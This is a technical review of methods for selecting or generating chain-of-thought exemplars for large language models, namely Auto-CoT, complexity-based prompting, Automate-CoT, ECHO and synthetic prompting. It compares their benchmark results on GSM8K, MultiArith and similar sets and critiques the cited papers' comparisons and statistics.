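# Choosing and generating chain-of-thought examples: Auto-CoT, complexity-based prompting and active prompting

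## Worked examples in prompts, and how much their choice matters

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. A user puts a few solved problems into the model's input, each with the working shown, and adds a new problem at the end. The model tends to follow the pattern and show its working before its answer. This makes large models more accurate on arithmetic and other problems that take several steps. Somebody has to supply the solved problems. Since 2022 researchers have proposed several ways of choosing them or having a model generate them, but they disagree about what makes a good example.

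A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text that the user supplies is the prompt. A few examples in the prompt can change the output a great deal, even though the model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Prompt Report* that "learn" is misleading, since the examples may only specify a task that the model could already do.

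Each solved problem in the prompt is an exemplar. In chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting it has a question, a rationale (the written reasoning steps) and an answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this one, slightly reworded:

> Question: Roger has 5 tennis balls. He buys 2 cans with 3 balls in each. How many does he have now?
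>
> Rationale: Roger started with 5 balls. Two cans of 3 make 6 more. 5 + 6 = 11.
>
> Answer: 11.

A plain few-shot prompt gives several example questions with their answers, and few-shot CoT adds a rationale between each question and its answer. Manual-CoT is few-shot CoT with handwritten exemplars, usually those of Wei and colleagues. They wrote eight for arithmetic and used the same eight, without tuning them, on every arithmetic benchmark except a multiple-choice one. Placing the rationale before the answer matters. On one arithmetic benchmark, LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, solved 14.3% of the problems with the rationale before the answer, 6.1% with it after the answer, and 6.5% with no rationale.

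Models can be prompted to reason without exemplars. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) did this with an instruction alone, a method now known as zero-shot CoT. This method runs the model twice. The first prompt contains the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model writes out some reasoning. The second prompt repeats the first prompt and the reasoning, then adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" so that the model produces a bare answer. Few-shot CoT needs only one run because every exemplar ends in a fixed phrase, and the model reproduces it.

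That leaves the question of how to pick each token. Greedy decoding takes the likeliest one every time, so a prompt yields a single answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed an alternative. The model answers the same question many times (40 in their main experiments) with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A program then ignores the reasoning and counts the final answers. If the samples end in answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, it returns

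$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

which is just the commonest answer. The idea is that correct chains of reasoning tend to meet at the same answer by different routes, while mistaken ones scatter. Self-consistency multiplies the cost, and it works only where a program can tell whether two answers are the same.

### The benchmarks and the models of 2022

Most of the original evidence comes from school arithmetic. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, because even the largest models of the time did badly on such problems. According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a standard solution takes two to eight calculations. One of the easier problems is to find how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half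 as many clips in May.

MultiArith is an easier set of 600 questions. In *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used it to develop Auto-CoT, a method in which the model writes its own rationales. Amini and colleagues released MathQA, another collection of math word problems, in 2019. It appears mainly in work on long rationales.

Most of the experiments used two OpenAI models. The first, text-davinci-002, is a version of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions. The second, code-davinci-002, also known as Codex, is a base model that lacks that training but is better at handling code. In *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, Shum, Diao and Zhang (2023) say they ran most of their extra tests on Codex because it was the most capable model available to them and OpenAI was not yet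 charging for it. Both models are long out of date, so the scores below don't reflect how current models perform.

| Model and prompt | GSM8K (%) | MultiArith (%) |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, plain few-shot | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| text-davinci-002, zero-shot CoT | 40.7 | 78.7 |
| text-davinci-002, Manual-CoT | 46.9 | 91.7 |
| code-davinci-002, plain few-shot | 19.7 | 44.0 |
| code-davinci-002, Manual-CoT | 63.1 | 96.2 |
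| code-davinci-002, Manual-CoT with self-consistency | 78.0 | 100.0 |

The zero-shot row comes from Kojima and colleagues, the self-consistency row from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from Wei and colleagues. On text-davinci-002, most of the improvement over plain prompting comes from the instruction alone, without any exemplars. Kojima and colleagues also tried Manual-CoT with only two exemplars, which scored 41.3% on GSM8K, barely above the instruction alone.

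### Different authors, different scores

Wei and colleagues tested how much accuracy depends on who writes the rationales. Three co-authors independently wrote rationales for the same questions, with no guidance beyond writing down the steps. Accuracy varied most on a toy task in which a coin starts heads up, the prompt lists who flips it and who does not, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. LaMDA scored 99.6% with Annotator A's rationales, 77.5% with B's and 71.4% with C's. With plain prompting it scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Chain of thought beat plain prompting with all three annotators on every task tested.

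So a set of rationales can be clearly useful and still score 28 points lower than another set. But the ranking of the annotators did not hold across tasks. Annotator C, the worst of the three on coins, was the best on GSM8K, with 17.6% against 14.3% for A and 15.5% for B. A deliberately terse version of A's rationales fell to 11.1% on GSM8K but beat A's original by two points on SVAMP, another set of word problems. These results don't show a generally good way to write a rationale. Wei and colleagues also mention that two co-authors failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

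Exemplars from the wrong task can be worse than none. When Kojima and colleagues placed commonsense multiple-choice exemplars before MultiArith questions, text-davinci-002's accuracy dropped from 88.2% to 27.0%, far below the 78.7% the model reached with only an instruction.

### Order against rationales

In 2021, Tony Zhao and colleagues showed that reordering exemplars without reasoning steps could move GPT-3's accuracy on a sentiment classification task from 54.3% to 93.4%. Order seemed to matter less for chain-of-thought exemplars. Zhang and colleagues say that reordering them changes results by less than 2% in most tasks, but they cite Wei and colleagues for this and did not test it themselves.

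Ye and Durrett (2023), in *Explanation Selection Using Unlabeled Data for Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, seem to contradict this. Working mainly with code-davinci-002, they tested the same exemplars in 16 random orders, and GSM8K accuracy ranged from 58.0% to 64.6%. They then kept the questions and swapped the rationales, in 16 random combinations. The model had written the alternative rationales, and they kept only those that reached the correct answer.

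| Task | Lowest to highest, 16 orders (%) | Lowest to highest, 16 sets of rationales (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 58.0 to 64.6 | 57.7 to 66.0 |
| ECQA (commonsense) | 71.8 to 76.2 | 72.7 to 78.6 |
| E-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 68.7 to 76.2 | 60.3 to 80.1 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 70.5 to 76.8 | 69.8 to 76.5 |

Ye and Durrett conclude that changing the rationales matters more than changing the order of the examples. That holds on three of the four tasks, but the difference is large only on E-SNLI. On GSM8K, the spread is 8.3 points across sets of rationales and 6.6 across orders. On StrategyQA, the best reordering slightly beat the best set of rationales.

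The 6.6-point spread and the "less than 2%" figure conflict less than they seem to, because they are different measures. Wei and colleagues report standard deviations over five orders, which are below 2 points on seven of nine tasks with Annotator A's rationales. Ye and Durrett report the gap between the best and worst of 16 draws. If scores are roughly normally distributed, that gap is about 3.5 standard deviations, so 6.6 points implies a standard deviation of about 1.9. The models also differ, and LaMDA solved so few GSM8K problems that its score could not vary much.

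The coin task is an exception. With Annotator C's rationales, the standard deviation across exemplar orders was 11.1 points. Wei and colleagues suspect this happens because several exemplars in a row with the same answer push the model towards that answer.

Shum and colleagues also tested exemplar order to support Automate-CoT, their method for selecting exemplars automatically. They shuffled the Manual-CoT exemplars ten times on GSM8K, and the worst order scored 59.8%. They compare this with the 63.1% in Wei and colleagues and conclude that order sensitivity persists. The comparison is weak. They call 63.1% an average, but Wei and colleagues averaged over orders only for LaMDA and ran every other model with a single order. Wang and colleagues got 60.1% with the same model, the same eight exemplars and greedy decoding, so much of the gap appears without deliberate shuffling. When Shum and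 colleagues reordered their own selected exemplars five times, GSM8K scores stayed between 66.6% and 67.8%, compared with 68.4% for the selected order.

In any comparison of methods on these models, a gain of two or three points on GSM8K, measured with one prompt and one exemplar order, is no bigger than the difference between those two papers' scores. The papers came from overlapping teams at Google and used the same model and exemplars.

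The choice of examples matters even less with self-consistency. Ye and Durrett built a method to search for better rationales. On GSM8K, the rationales it found beat the original human-written ones by 3.1 points with a vote over 5 samples (73.5% against 70.4%) and by 1.1 points with 40. These figures come from a single set of exemplars, but they suggest that sampling more answers can partly compensate for a mediocre prompt.

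### Length and style

Shum and colleagues' most informative test concerns complexity, which they measure as the number of reasoning steps in a rationale. They compared the handwritten exemplars, which have two or three steps, with eight exemplars of nine steps each, and sorted the GSM8K test questions by the number of steps they require. The handwritten exemplars scored higher on two-step questions (82.5% to 69.6%) and three-step questions (71.6% to 62.7%). The long exemplars scored higher on questions of four or more steps, including six-step questions (44.3% to 29.5%).

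Overall, the short exemplars scored slightly higher, 61.8% to 59.4%. But just over half of the 1,319 test questions need only two or three steps, so the overall figure depends as much on the make-up of GSM8K as on the exemplars. A harder test set would have favoured the long exemplars. Shum and colleagues suspect that a mismatch between the length of the exemplars and the length the question needs lowers accuracy.

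Their own selection, a mixture of lengths, reached 68.2%. They credit the mixture, but they had also tuned the selection on labelled questions, which could explain part of the gain. There was also only one set of nine-step exemplars, so the effect of length is hard to separate from other peculiarities of those eight problems. Ye and Durrett isolated length better by holding the questions fixed. Choosing the longest available rationale for each question gave 61.8% on GSM8K, against 62.6% for the original rationales. They stress that they had adapted the complexity idea, whose inventors had not designed it for rewriting fixed exemplars.

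To test the effect of style, Shum and colleagues rewrote eight selected exemplars to read worse, without changing the order or the number of steps. The originals scored 2 points higher. In their experience, good rationales are formal and detailed, with explicit connecting words and few abbreviations, but they admit they have no rigorous definition of good style. They also cite the 28-point gap on the coin task as evidence that style matters. That gap is far larger than any they measured themselves, and it comes from a different model on an unusually unstable task.

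Researchers disagree about which exemplars to choose. Zhang and colleagues want varied questions, preferably short ones with short rationales, because long rationales are more often wrong when a model writes them. Complexity-based prompting picks the exemplars with the most reasoning steps, which a preference for short rationales would exclude. Active prompting ignores length and asks people to write rationales for the questions on which the model's answers differ most. Other researchers doubt that the choice matters much for strong models.

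## Auto-CoT: varied questions with reasoning written by the model

Auto-CoT is for users who have many questions but no worked solutions or even answers. The model writes the rationales with zero-shot CoT, and nobody checks them, so some will be wrong. Zhang and colleagues designed the method around the finding that these mistakes do the most harm when the exemplars resemble the new question.

### Misleading by similarity

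An obvious way to pick exemplars is similarity retrieval, which means looking up the stored questions most like the new one. Zhang and colleagues tried this first, on text-davinci-002. They used Sentence-BERT, a small language model that maps sentences with similar meanings to nearby vectors. For each test question, they took the eight other questions whose vectors were closest in direction, had the model write a rationale and answer for each, and put the results in the prompt. For comparison, they picked eight questions at random.

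| Exemplars | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) | AQuA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot CoT) | 78.7 | 40.7 | 33.5 |
| Manual-CoT | 91.7 | 46.9 | 35.8 |
| Random questions | 86.2 | 47.6 | 36.2 |
| Most similar questions | 82.8 | 48.0 | 39.7 |

On MultiArith, where the model wrote the rationales, retrieval scored 3.4 points lower than random choice. On GSM8K and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra problems), Zhang and colleagues used the human-written rationales that come with the training questions, and retrieval scored highest. They conclude that retrieval works if the rationales are correct.

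The table alone is weak support for this. They tried no dataset with both kinds of rationale, so the datasets could explain the difference. Retrieval beat random choice by about five questions out of 1,319 on GSM8K and by nine out of 254 on AQuA.

A breakdown of the mistakes is more convincing. Zero-shot CoT got 128 of the 600 MultiArith questions wrong. With retrieved exemplars, the model still got 60 of those 128 wrong (46.9%), compared with 33 (25.8%) with random exemplars. The overall scores imply about 103 mistakes with retrieved exemplars and 83 with random ones, which leaves about 43 and 50 mistakes on the questions that zero-shot CoT had answered correctly. Retrieval did slightly better on those questions, so its lower overall score comes entirely from the questions that zero-shot CoT had got wrong.

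One of these questions is how long a chef will take to finish cooking 15 potatoes if 8 are already cooked and each takes 9 minutes. Seven are left, so the answer is 7 × 9 = 63 minutes. Similarity retrieval found other potato questions that differ only in their numbers. In one, the chef has cooked 5 of 13 potatoes at 6 minutes each. The model correctly worked out 48 minutes for the remaining 8, but added 30 minutes for the potatoes already cooked and answered 78. With exemplars like this in the prompt, it made the same mistake on the 15-potato question and answered 8 × 9 + 7 × 9 = 135 minutes.

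With random exemplars it answered 63. Both random exemplars that Zhang and colleagues print are also wrong, including one they mark as correct, which divides 79 − 44 pictures among 5 albums and gets 15 instead of 7. But neither counts work already done. Zhang and colleagues use the term "misleading by similarity" for copying mistakes from similar exemplars.

The model's mistakes are also concentrated among similar questions. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the 600 questions into eight clusters by similarity, zero-shot CoT answered 52.3% of the questions in one cluster incorrectly. For a new question from that cluster, retrieval by similarity will tend to select examples from the same cluster, about half of which will have wrong answers.

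Later results suggest that wrong answers are only part of the problem. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested similarity retrieval on five Llama and Qwen models, using up to 128 exemplars with the datasets' own rationales. On geometry, number theory and a test of reasoning about long narratives, the most similar exemplars did worse than either the least similar ones or an unsorted set. They did better than the least similar ones on a task that only required sorting bank customers' queries by type. Chung and colleagues explain that two questions can look alike but need different methods, so even a correct rationale can lead the model to use the wrong method.

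Shum and colleagues found a smaller effect with gpt-3.5-turbo. They retrieved exemplars with BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by shared words. This retrieval averaged 72.6% over eleven tasks, against 73.6% for Manual-CoT. They attribute the gap to misleading by similarity. However, their method discards rationales that end in wrong answers. If BM25 searched the same filtered pool, copied wrong answers can't explain the gap.

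*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) treats reliability and relevance as separate problems. A rationale can be correct for its own question but useless for another. The proposed system filters rationales by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to improve reliability, and uses retrieval to improve relevance. Auto-CoT mostly addresses reliability.

### How Auto-CoT builds a prompt

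Auto-CoT takes one exemplar from each cluster, so that no single type of mistake can fill the prompt. It works as follows:

1. Sentence-BERT turns each question $q$ into a vector $v(q)$.
2. The k-means algorithm sorts the vectors into $k$ clusters, where $k$ is the number of exemplars wanted. It searches for clusters $C_1, \dots, C_k$, with average vectors $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ as their centres, that make this sum small:

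$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{q \in C_i} \lVert v(q) - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

3. In each cluster, the program starts with the question closest to the centre. The model writes a rationale and an answer with zero-shot CoT.
4. The program accepts the result if the question has at most 60 tokens and the rationale at most 5 steps, which it counts by line breaks. On arithmetic tasks other than AQuA, the answer must also appear in the rationale. Otherwise the program tries the next closest question.
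5. The $k$ accepted exemplars go in front of every test question, followed by "Let's think step by step".

Auto-CoT uses eight exemplars for most tasks and four to seven for the rest, the same numbers as Manual-CoT. It uses the same exemplars for every question in a dataset, unlike similarity retrieval.

The rule that the answer must appear in the rationale comes from a test on MultiArith. Zhang and colleagues took the Manual-CoT exemplars, which scored 91.7%, and shuffled one component at a time. Accuracy fell to 73.8% with shuffled questions, 43.8% with shuffled rationales and 17.0% with shuffled answers. A mismatch between rationale and answer is therefore especially harmful, and zero-shot CoT sometimes produces one.

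Zhang and colleagues also give a probability argument for sampling from different clusters. Suppose that all the questions the model gets wrong lie in one of eight clusters. They say this gives a "higher than 7/8 = 87.5% chance" that all eight exemplars are correct. That is a mistake. Under their assumption, the seven exemplars from the other clusters are certain to be correct, so at least 87.5% of the exemplars are correct. Whether all eight are correct depends on the last one. If the program draws it at random from a cluster with a 52.3% error rate, the probability is

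$$1^7 \times (1 - 0.523) = 0.477,$$

or 47.7%. The assumption is also generous. For all 128 mistakes to fit in a cluster with that error rate, the cluster would have to hold about 245 of the 600 questions.

Auto-CoT did better than this on MultiArith because it doesn't pick questions at random. Over three runs, its prompts contained an average of 0.3 wrong exemplars out of eight. Without the limits on length and the answer check, the average was 1.3. The average was higher on other tasks, at 1.7 out of eight on GSM8K and 2.7 out of seven on CSQA, a set of commonsense multiple-choice questions. On StrategyQA it was 2.3 out of six with or without the limits.

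The exemplars that Zhang and colleagues print include some of these failures. In one from GSM8K, a shop has 100 customers on the first day, 150 on the second and 500 in total over the three days. The rationale gives 500 as the number for the third day, but the correct number is 250. In one from AQuA, a car has to cover the same distance in half the time, and in the rationale it drives six times as fast.

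### Results on ten benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested Auto-CoT on text-davinci-002 and averaged three runs.

| Benchmark | Plain few-shot (%) | Manual-CoT (%) | Auto-CoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 33.8 | 91.7 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 15.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 |
| AddSub | 83.3 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| AQuA | 24.8 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| SingleEq | 82.7 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| SVAMP | 65.7 | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| CSQA (commonsense) | 79.5 | 73.5 | 74.4 |
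| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 65.9 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Last letters of names | 0.2 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| Coin flips | 57.2 | 97.2 | 99.9 |

Auto-CoT matches or beats Manual-CoT on all ten datasets, a good result for a method that needs no handwritten rationales. But its median lead is only 0.7 points. On GSM8K the lead is one point, or 13 questions, and rewording or reordering a prompt can change the score by more than that. On the two commonsense datasets, plain few-shot prompting beats both methods.

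The comparison has other weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues took the Manual-CoT and plain few-shot scores from Wei and colleagues instead of running those prompts themselves. Manual-CoT also reuses its exemplars across most of the arithmetic datasets, while Auto-CoT builds new ones from each dataset. This is a practical advantage, but some of Auto-CoT's lead may come from using questions from the same dataset as the test questions, whether or not they are varied.

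With Codex, Auto-CoT beat Manual-CoT on AddSub (91.9% to 84.6%) and GSM8K (62.8% to 59.4%) but lost on MultiArith (93.2% to 96.8%). Its 3.4-point lead on GSM8K depends on the baseline, since Wei and colleagues reported 63.1% for Manual-CoT, 0.3 points above Auto-CoT's score.

It is also unclear how much the variety helps. In a separate test on MultiArith, Zhang and colleagues used only exemplars with correct answers. Choosing a random question from each cluster gave 89.2% accuracy, only three points more than choosing randomly from the whole set with mistakes left in. Choosing the question closest to each cluster's centre gave 93.7%, and choosing the farthest gave 88.7%. On this dataset, picking typical questions seems to matter at least as much as covering every cluster.

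Jin and Lu (2024), in *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought*, tested both methods on newer models and found that Auto-CoT no longer matched handwritten exemplars. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, Auto-CoT averaged 79.2% over the ten benchmarks and the handwritten exemplars 80.9%. On Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, the averages were 71.7% and 74.8%. Most of the Mixtral gap comes from coin flips, where Auto-CoT scored 71.4% and the handwritten exemplars 97.0%. The handwritten rationales count the flips and check whether the total is even, while the model's own rationales follow the coin from person to person, which Mixtral did badly. On arithmetic, Auto-CoT was ahead by 1.5 points.

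### Wrong exemplars and a stream of questions

Zhang and colleagues tested how many mistakes Auto-CoT can tolerate by varying the share of wrong exemplars on MultiArith. Accuracy did not fall much even when half were wrong. It fell more when they took all the exemplars from the same cluster as the test question, as misleading by similarity would predict. They ran this test on only one fairly easy dataset.

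Other studies give this some support. Jin and Lu mention an AQuA prompt that beat the handwritten one even though two of its four exemplars had wrong answers. Chung and colleagues found that rationales a model had written itself worked better than the dataset's, even when some ended in wrong answers, and better than those from a stronger model. They think a model follows its own style of reasoning more easily. The advantage shrinks as models get stronger.

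Auto-CoT needs a pool of questions before it can answer any of them, and in these experiments the pool was the test set without its answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried a streaming version on MultiArith, with questions arriving in batches of 30. The model answers the first batch with zero-shot CoT, and its rationales are stored. For each later batch, the program builds exemplars from everything stored so far, then adds the new answers. From the second batch on, accuracy was close to that of Manual-CoT. However, the stored answers are unchecked, and MultiArith questions are much alike, while a real stream might change subject.

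### Filtering by known answers

Automate-CoT, the method of Shum and colleagues, filters out wrong rationales by using questions with known answers. The model writes one rationale per question, and the program discards those that reach the wrong answer, until it has 100 candidates. This catches mistakes like the one in the potato example, but a wrong rationale can still pass if it reaches the right answer by luck.

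The program then learns which candidates to use. Each place $i$ in the prompt has a probability distribution $p_i$ over the candidates. The program draws $I$ complete prompts $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(I)}$ and measures the loss $\mathcal{L}$ of each on training questions, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. It then estimates the gradient for each place:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{I-1} \sum_{k=1}^{I} \left( \mathcal{L}(T^{(k)}) - \bar{\mathcal{L}} \right) \nabla_{p_i} \log P(t_i^{(k)})$$

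Here $t_i^{(k)}$ is the exemplar in place $i$ of prompt $k$, and $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is the average loss. A step against this gradient raises the probability of exemplars that appeared in prompts with below-average loss. Shum and colleagues used 100 training questions and another 100 questions to choose the final combination of exemplars.

On text-davinci-002, Automate-CoT beat Auto-CoT on GSM8K (49.7% to 47.9%) and SVAMP (73.3% to 69.5%), but lost on the last-letter task (58.9% to 59.7%). On Codex, it led by 4.8 points on GSM8K. In these tests, Automate-CoT used handwritten exemplars to generate its first rationales. When it started from zero-shot CoT instead, it scored 49.1% on GSM8K and led Auto-CoT by only 0.2 points. For that comparison, Shum and colleagues list Auto-CoT's score as 48.9%, not 47.9%.

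Their later test on gpt-3.5-turbo is more useful because it compares several ways of choosing exemplars. Over eleven tasks, exemplars chosen by k-means clustering averaged 73.8%, about the same as Manual-CoT, and Automate-CoT averaged 76.4%. So learning the selection helps, but it takes a few hundred labelled questions, and Auto-CoT's main attraction is that it needs none. Automate-CoT also needs a large enough pool, since with only 10 candidates it did no better than Manual-CoT.

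*ACIL* (Chu, 2026) reuses the name Auto-CoT and the steps of generating, filtering and selecting, but leaves out the clustering. Its experiments use models about the size of GPT-2 on synthetic regression and next-word prediction, so they provide little evidence about whether the approach helps current models reason.

### Rewriting the rationales

Jin and Lu's method, ECHO, starts from Auto-CoT's exemplars and needs no labels. They think varied exemplars have a drawback, because the rationales follow different patterns and the model has no consistent one to imitate. ECHO picks an exemplar at random, removes its rationale and has the model write a new one with the other exemplars in the prompt. One round does this for every exemplar. After a few rounds the rationales look much alike, with openings such as "First, we need to find".

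With one round on GPT-3.5-Turbo, ECHO averaged 80.9%, level with handwritten exemplars and 1.7 points above Auto-CoT. With four rounds and a larger starting set, it reached 82.0%. That figure is somewhat inflated because Jin and Lu chose four rounds after comparing scores on the same benchmarks. On Mixtral, this version scored 74.0%, below the handwritten exemplars.

ECHO doesn't check whether the shared pattern is correct, and too many rounds make it worse. After 32 rounds, the model combined several steps into one complicated equation. ECHO also depends on the questions being similar. When Jin and Lu mixed GSM8K and StrategyQA questions in one pool, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 74.2% on GSM8K and from 59.7% to 58.0% on StrategyQA.

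The prompting method made little difference with a stronger model. On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 92.4% with ECHO, 92.3% with zero-shot CoT, 91.9% with Auto-CoT and 90.9% with handwritten examples.

### Writing new questions and choosing the hardest

*Synthetic Prompting* (Shao, Gong and colleagues, 2023) does not need a pool of questions. It starts with two to eight solved examples and has the model invent more. Given a topic word and a target number of steps, the model first writes the reasoning, as a short computer program with numbered steps, and then writes a question to fit it. When the model wrote questions without reasoning first, only 37.5% of the examples selected for GSM8K were correct, compared with 100% with the full method.

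The model then writes three programs to solve each new question. If at least two of them give the same answer when run, the shortest of those becomes the rationale. Otherwise, the question is discarded. This agreement check replaces the comparison with known answers used in Automate-CoT.

Finally, the method sorts the new examples into clusters, as Auto-CoT does, but picks the example with the most reasoning steps from each cluster. For GSM8K, the selected rationales averaged 12.5 lines of code. Auto-CoT avoids long rationales because they are wrong more often, but that matters less once a vote has removed most of the wrong ones.

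Shao and colleagues compared several ways of choosing from the same invented examples, using text-davinci-003 and four starting examples. Colored Objects is a set of questions about the colours and positions of things in a row.

| Exemplars chosen | GSM8K (%) | Colored Objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 73.1 | 90.0 |
| Closest to each cluster's centre (as in Auto-CoT) | 73.0 | 93.6 |
| Most similar to the test question | 74.0 | 94.2 |
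| Most steps overall | 74.3 | 97.5 |
| Most steps in each cluster | 75.3 | 97.3 |

Auto-CoT's rule helped on Colored Objects but did no better than random choice on GSM8K. Similarity retrieval beat random choice on both tasks, perhaps because the vote had already removed most of the mistakes that retrieval would have spread. With two starting examples, though, it scored slightly lower than random choice on GSM8K (72.9% to 73.4%). Choosing the longest rationales did best on both tasks, and adding clustering gained one more point on GSM8K and nothing on Colored Objects.

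## Complexity-based and active prompting: demanding questions with reasoning written by people

Complexity-based prompting uses the rule that did best in that comparison, which is to choose the rationales with the most steps. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* for problems that people had already solved, so they were less worried about wrong rationales than a user of Auto-CoT would be. They expected hard examples to work better because a hard problem tends to contain easier ones.

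### Picking the examples with the most steps

Fu and colleagues count each line of a rationale as one step. They choose the eight examples with the most steps from a training set that includes written solutions, and use them in every prompt. On GSM8K, these examples average 9.0 steps, compared with 3.4 for the handwritten set of Wei and colleagues and 2.8 for eight random training examples.

When a dataset has no written solutions, Fu and colleagues pick the eight longest questions, since long questions tend to need more steps, and write rationales only for those.

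These are their results with Codex. The last two columns use self-consistency with 50 samples.

| Exemplars | GSM8K (%) | MultiArith (%) | MathQA (%) | GSM8K, vote (%) | MathQA, vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 61.0 | 95.8 | 29.3 | 74.6 | 55.0 |
| Random | 60.4 | 97.3 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 58.2 |
| Most steps | 66.6 | 95.8 | 47.3 | 82.6 | 58.6 |

The GSM8K result is good evidence for the method. Random examples from the same dataset did no better than the handwritten ones, so the 5.6-point gain can't come from familiarity with GSM8K's style. Voting didn't shrink the gain. But Wang and colleagues got 78.0% from the handwritten exemplars with 40 samples, so the baseline of 74.6% is rather low.

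The results differ on MathQA, where Fu and colleagues report a gain of 18.0 points, but random examples from the dataset already account for 11.2 of them. The handwritten examples come from outside the dataset, and any eight examples from inside it help a lot. With voting, the most complex examples beat random ones by only 0.4 points, or about two questions out of 600.

Results on other kinds of reasoning are mixed. On StrategyQA, exemplars with long questions scored 77.0% with text-davinci-002, against 66.9% for the handwritten set. With Codex they scored 73.9%, slightly below exemplars with short questions (74.4%). Fu and colleagues also list a 3.6-point gain for Codex on a task about dates, but that gain is over short questions, and the gain over the handwritten exemplars is 0.8 points.

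Small models did not benefit from complex exemplars. Flan-T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, scored 21.0% on GSM8K with either complex or random exemplars. On MultiArith, it scored two points lower with complex exemplars than with random ones.

### Steps, length and similarity

Prompts with more steps per exemplar also have more steps in total and more text. Fu and colleagues tried to separate these effects on validation sets of 200 questions, where each question changes accuracy by half a percentage point.

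| Prompt | GSM8K (%) | MathQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Many short exemplars, same total number of steps | 51.0 | 37.5 |
| Eight exemplars with as many steps, but short ones | 51.0 | 30.5 |
| Eight exemplars with the longest text | 57.0 | 31.0 |
| Eight exemplars with the most steps | 58.5 | 42.5 |

On GSM8K, the first row has 24 exemplars of three steps each and the last has eight exemplars of nine steps each. Both prompts contain 72 steps, so the total does not explain the 7.5-point gap. But eight nine-step exemplars with steps half as long also scored 51.0%, so having many steps per exemplar is not enough either. The exemplars with the longest text came within three questions of the best score, and they still averaged more than seven steps. Fu and colleagues conclude that steps per exemplar matter most, provided that each step is reasonably long, and MathQA supports this better than GSM8K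 does.

Small details of the prompt matter almost as much as the complexity of the exemplars. In the same series of tests, complex exemplars added 5.5 points on GSM8K, and changing "Q:" to "Question:" added another 4.0. Complex exemplars still beat the simplest ones by 10 to 15.5 points on GSM8K, whether the prompt used line breaks, full stops, semicolons or numbered steps.

Fu and colleagues also compared their rule with other ways of choosing:

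| Exemplars chosen | GSM8K (%) | MultiArith (%) | MathQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.5 | 86.5 | 33.0 |
| Closest to the centre of the dataset | 52.0 | 92.0 | 32.0 |
| Most similar to the new question | 56.0 | 88.0 | 69.5 |
| Most steps | 58.5 | 93.0 | 42.5 |

Similarity retrieval won on MathQA by 27 points. Many MathQA questions have near-copies in the training set that differ only in details such as the numbers, so the model can reuse the calculation. The drawback is that retrieval may pick any training question, so somebody has to write rationales for all of them (over 10,000, by Fu and colleagues' estimate) instead of eight. That matters for a new task, but MathQA already comes with solutions, so retrieval is the better choice there.

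Fu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which questions complex exemplars help with. In the text, they say that complex exemplars do about as well as simple ones on hard questions and better on easy ones, in both GSM8K and MathQA. In the caption to the chart of the same results, they say that simple exemplars do better on GSM8K questions of up to three steps and complex exemplars do better on longer ones. The caption is consistent with the test by Shum and colleagues, in which nine-step exemplars helped only on questions of four or more steps.

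### Voting among the longer answers

Fu and colleagues apply the same preference to the model's answers in a method they call complexity-based consistency. The model samples $N = 50$ chains of reasoning for a question, and a program takes the vote among only the $K$ chains with the most steps. With $K = N$, this is ordinary self-consistency. They found that the best $K$ was usually 30 to 40, and that voting among the simplest chains always did worse than voting among all 50. They think short chains are more likely to take shortcuts that happen to work on some questions. The gain from dropping the shorter chains is small. With Codex, accuracy rose from 82.6% to 82.9% on GSM8K and from 58.6% to 60.0% on MathQA.

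Later results favor shorter reasoning instead. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that wrong responses tend to be much longer than correct ones for most of the reasoning models tested. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), a vote among the three shortest chains beat a vote among all of them.

Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, keep every chain but give the shorter ones more weight. Initially, a chain of average length counts as 0.5 of a vote, one a standard deviation shorter as 0.73, and one a standard deviation longer as 0.27. The program then adjusts these weights as it works through the questions, treating the majority answer as correct. The method beat plain voting on GSM8K and MathQA for all four instruction-tuned models tested, by 0.9 to 7.4 points. They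 took the plain-voting scores from another paper, so some of the gain may come from differences in set-up.

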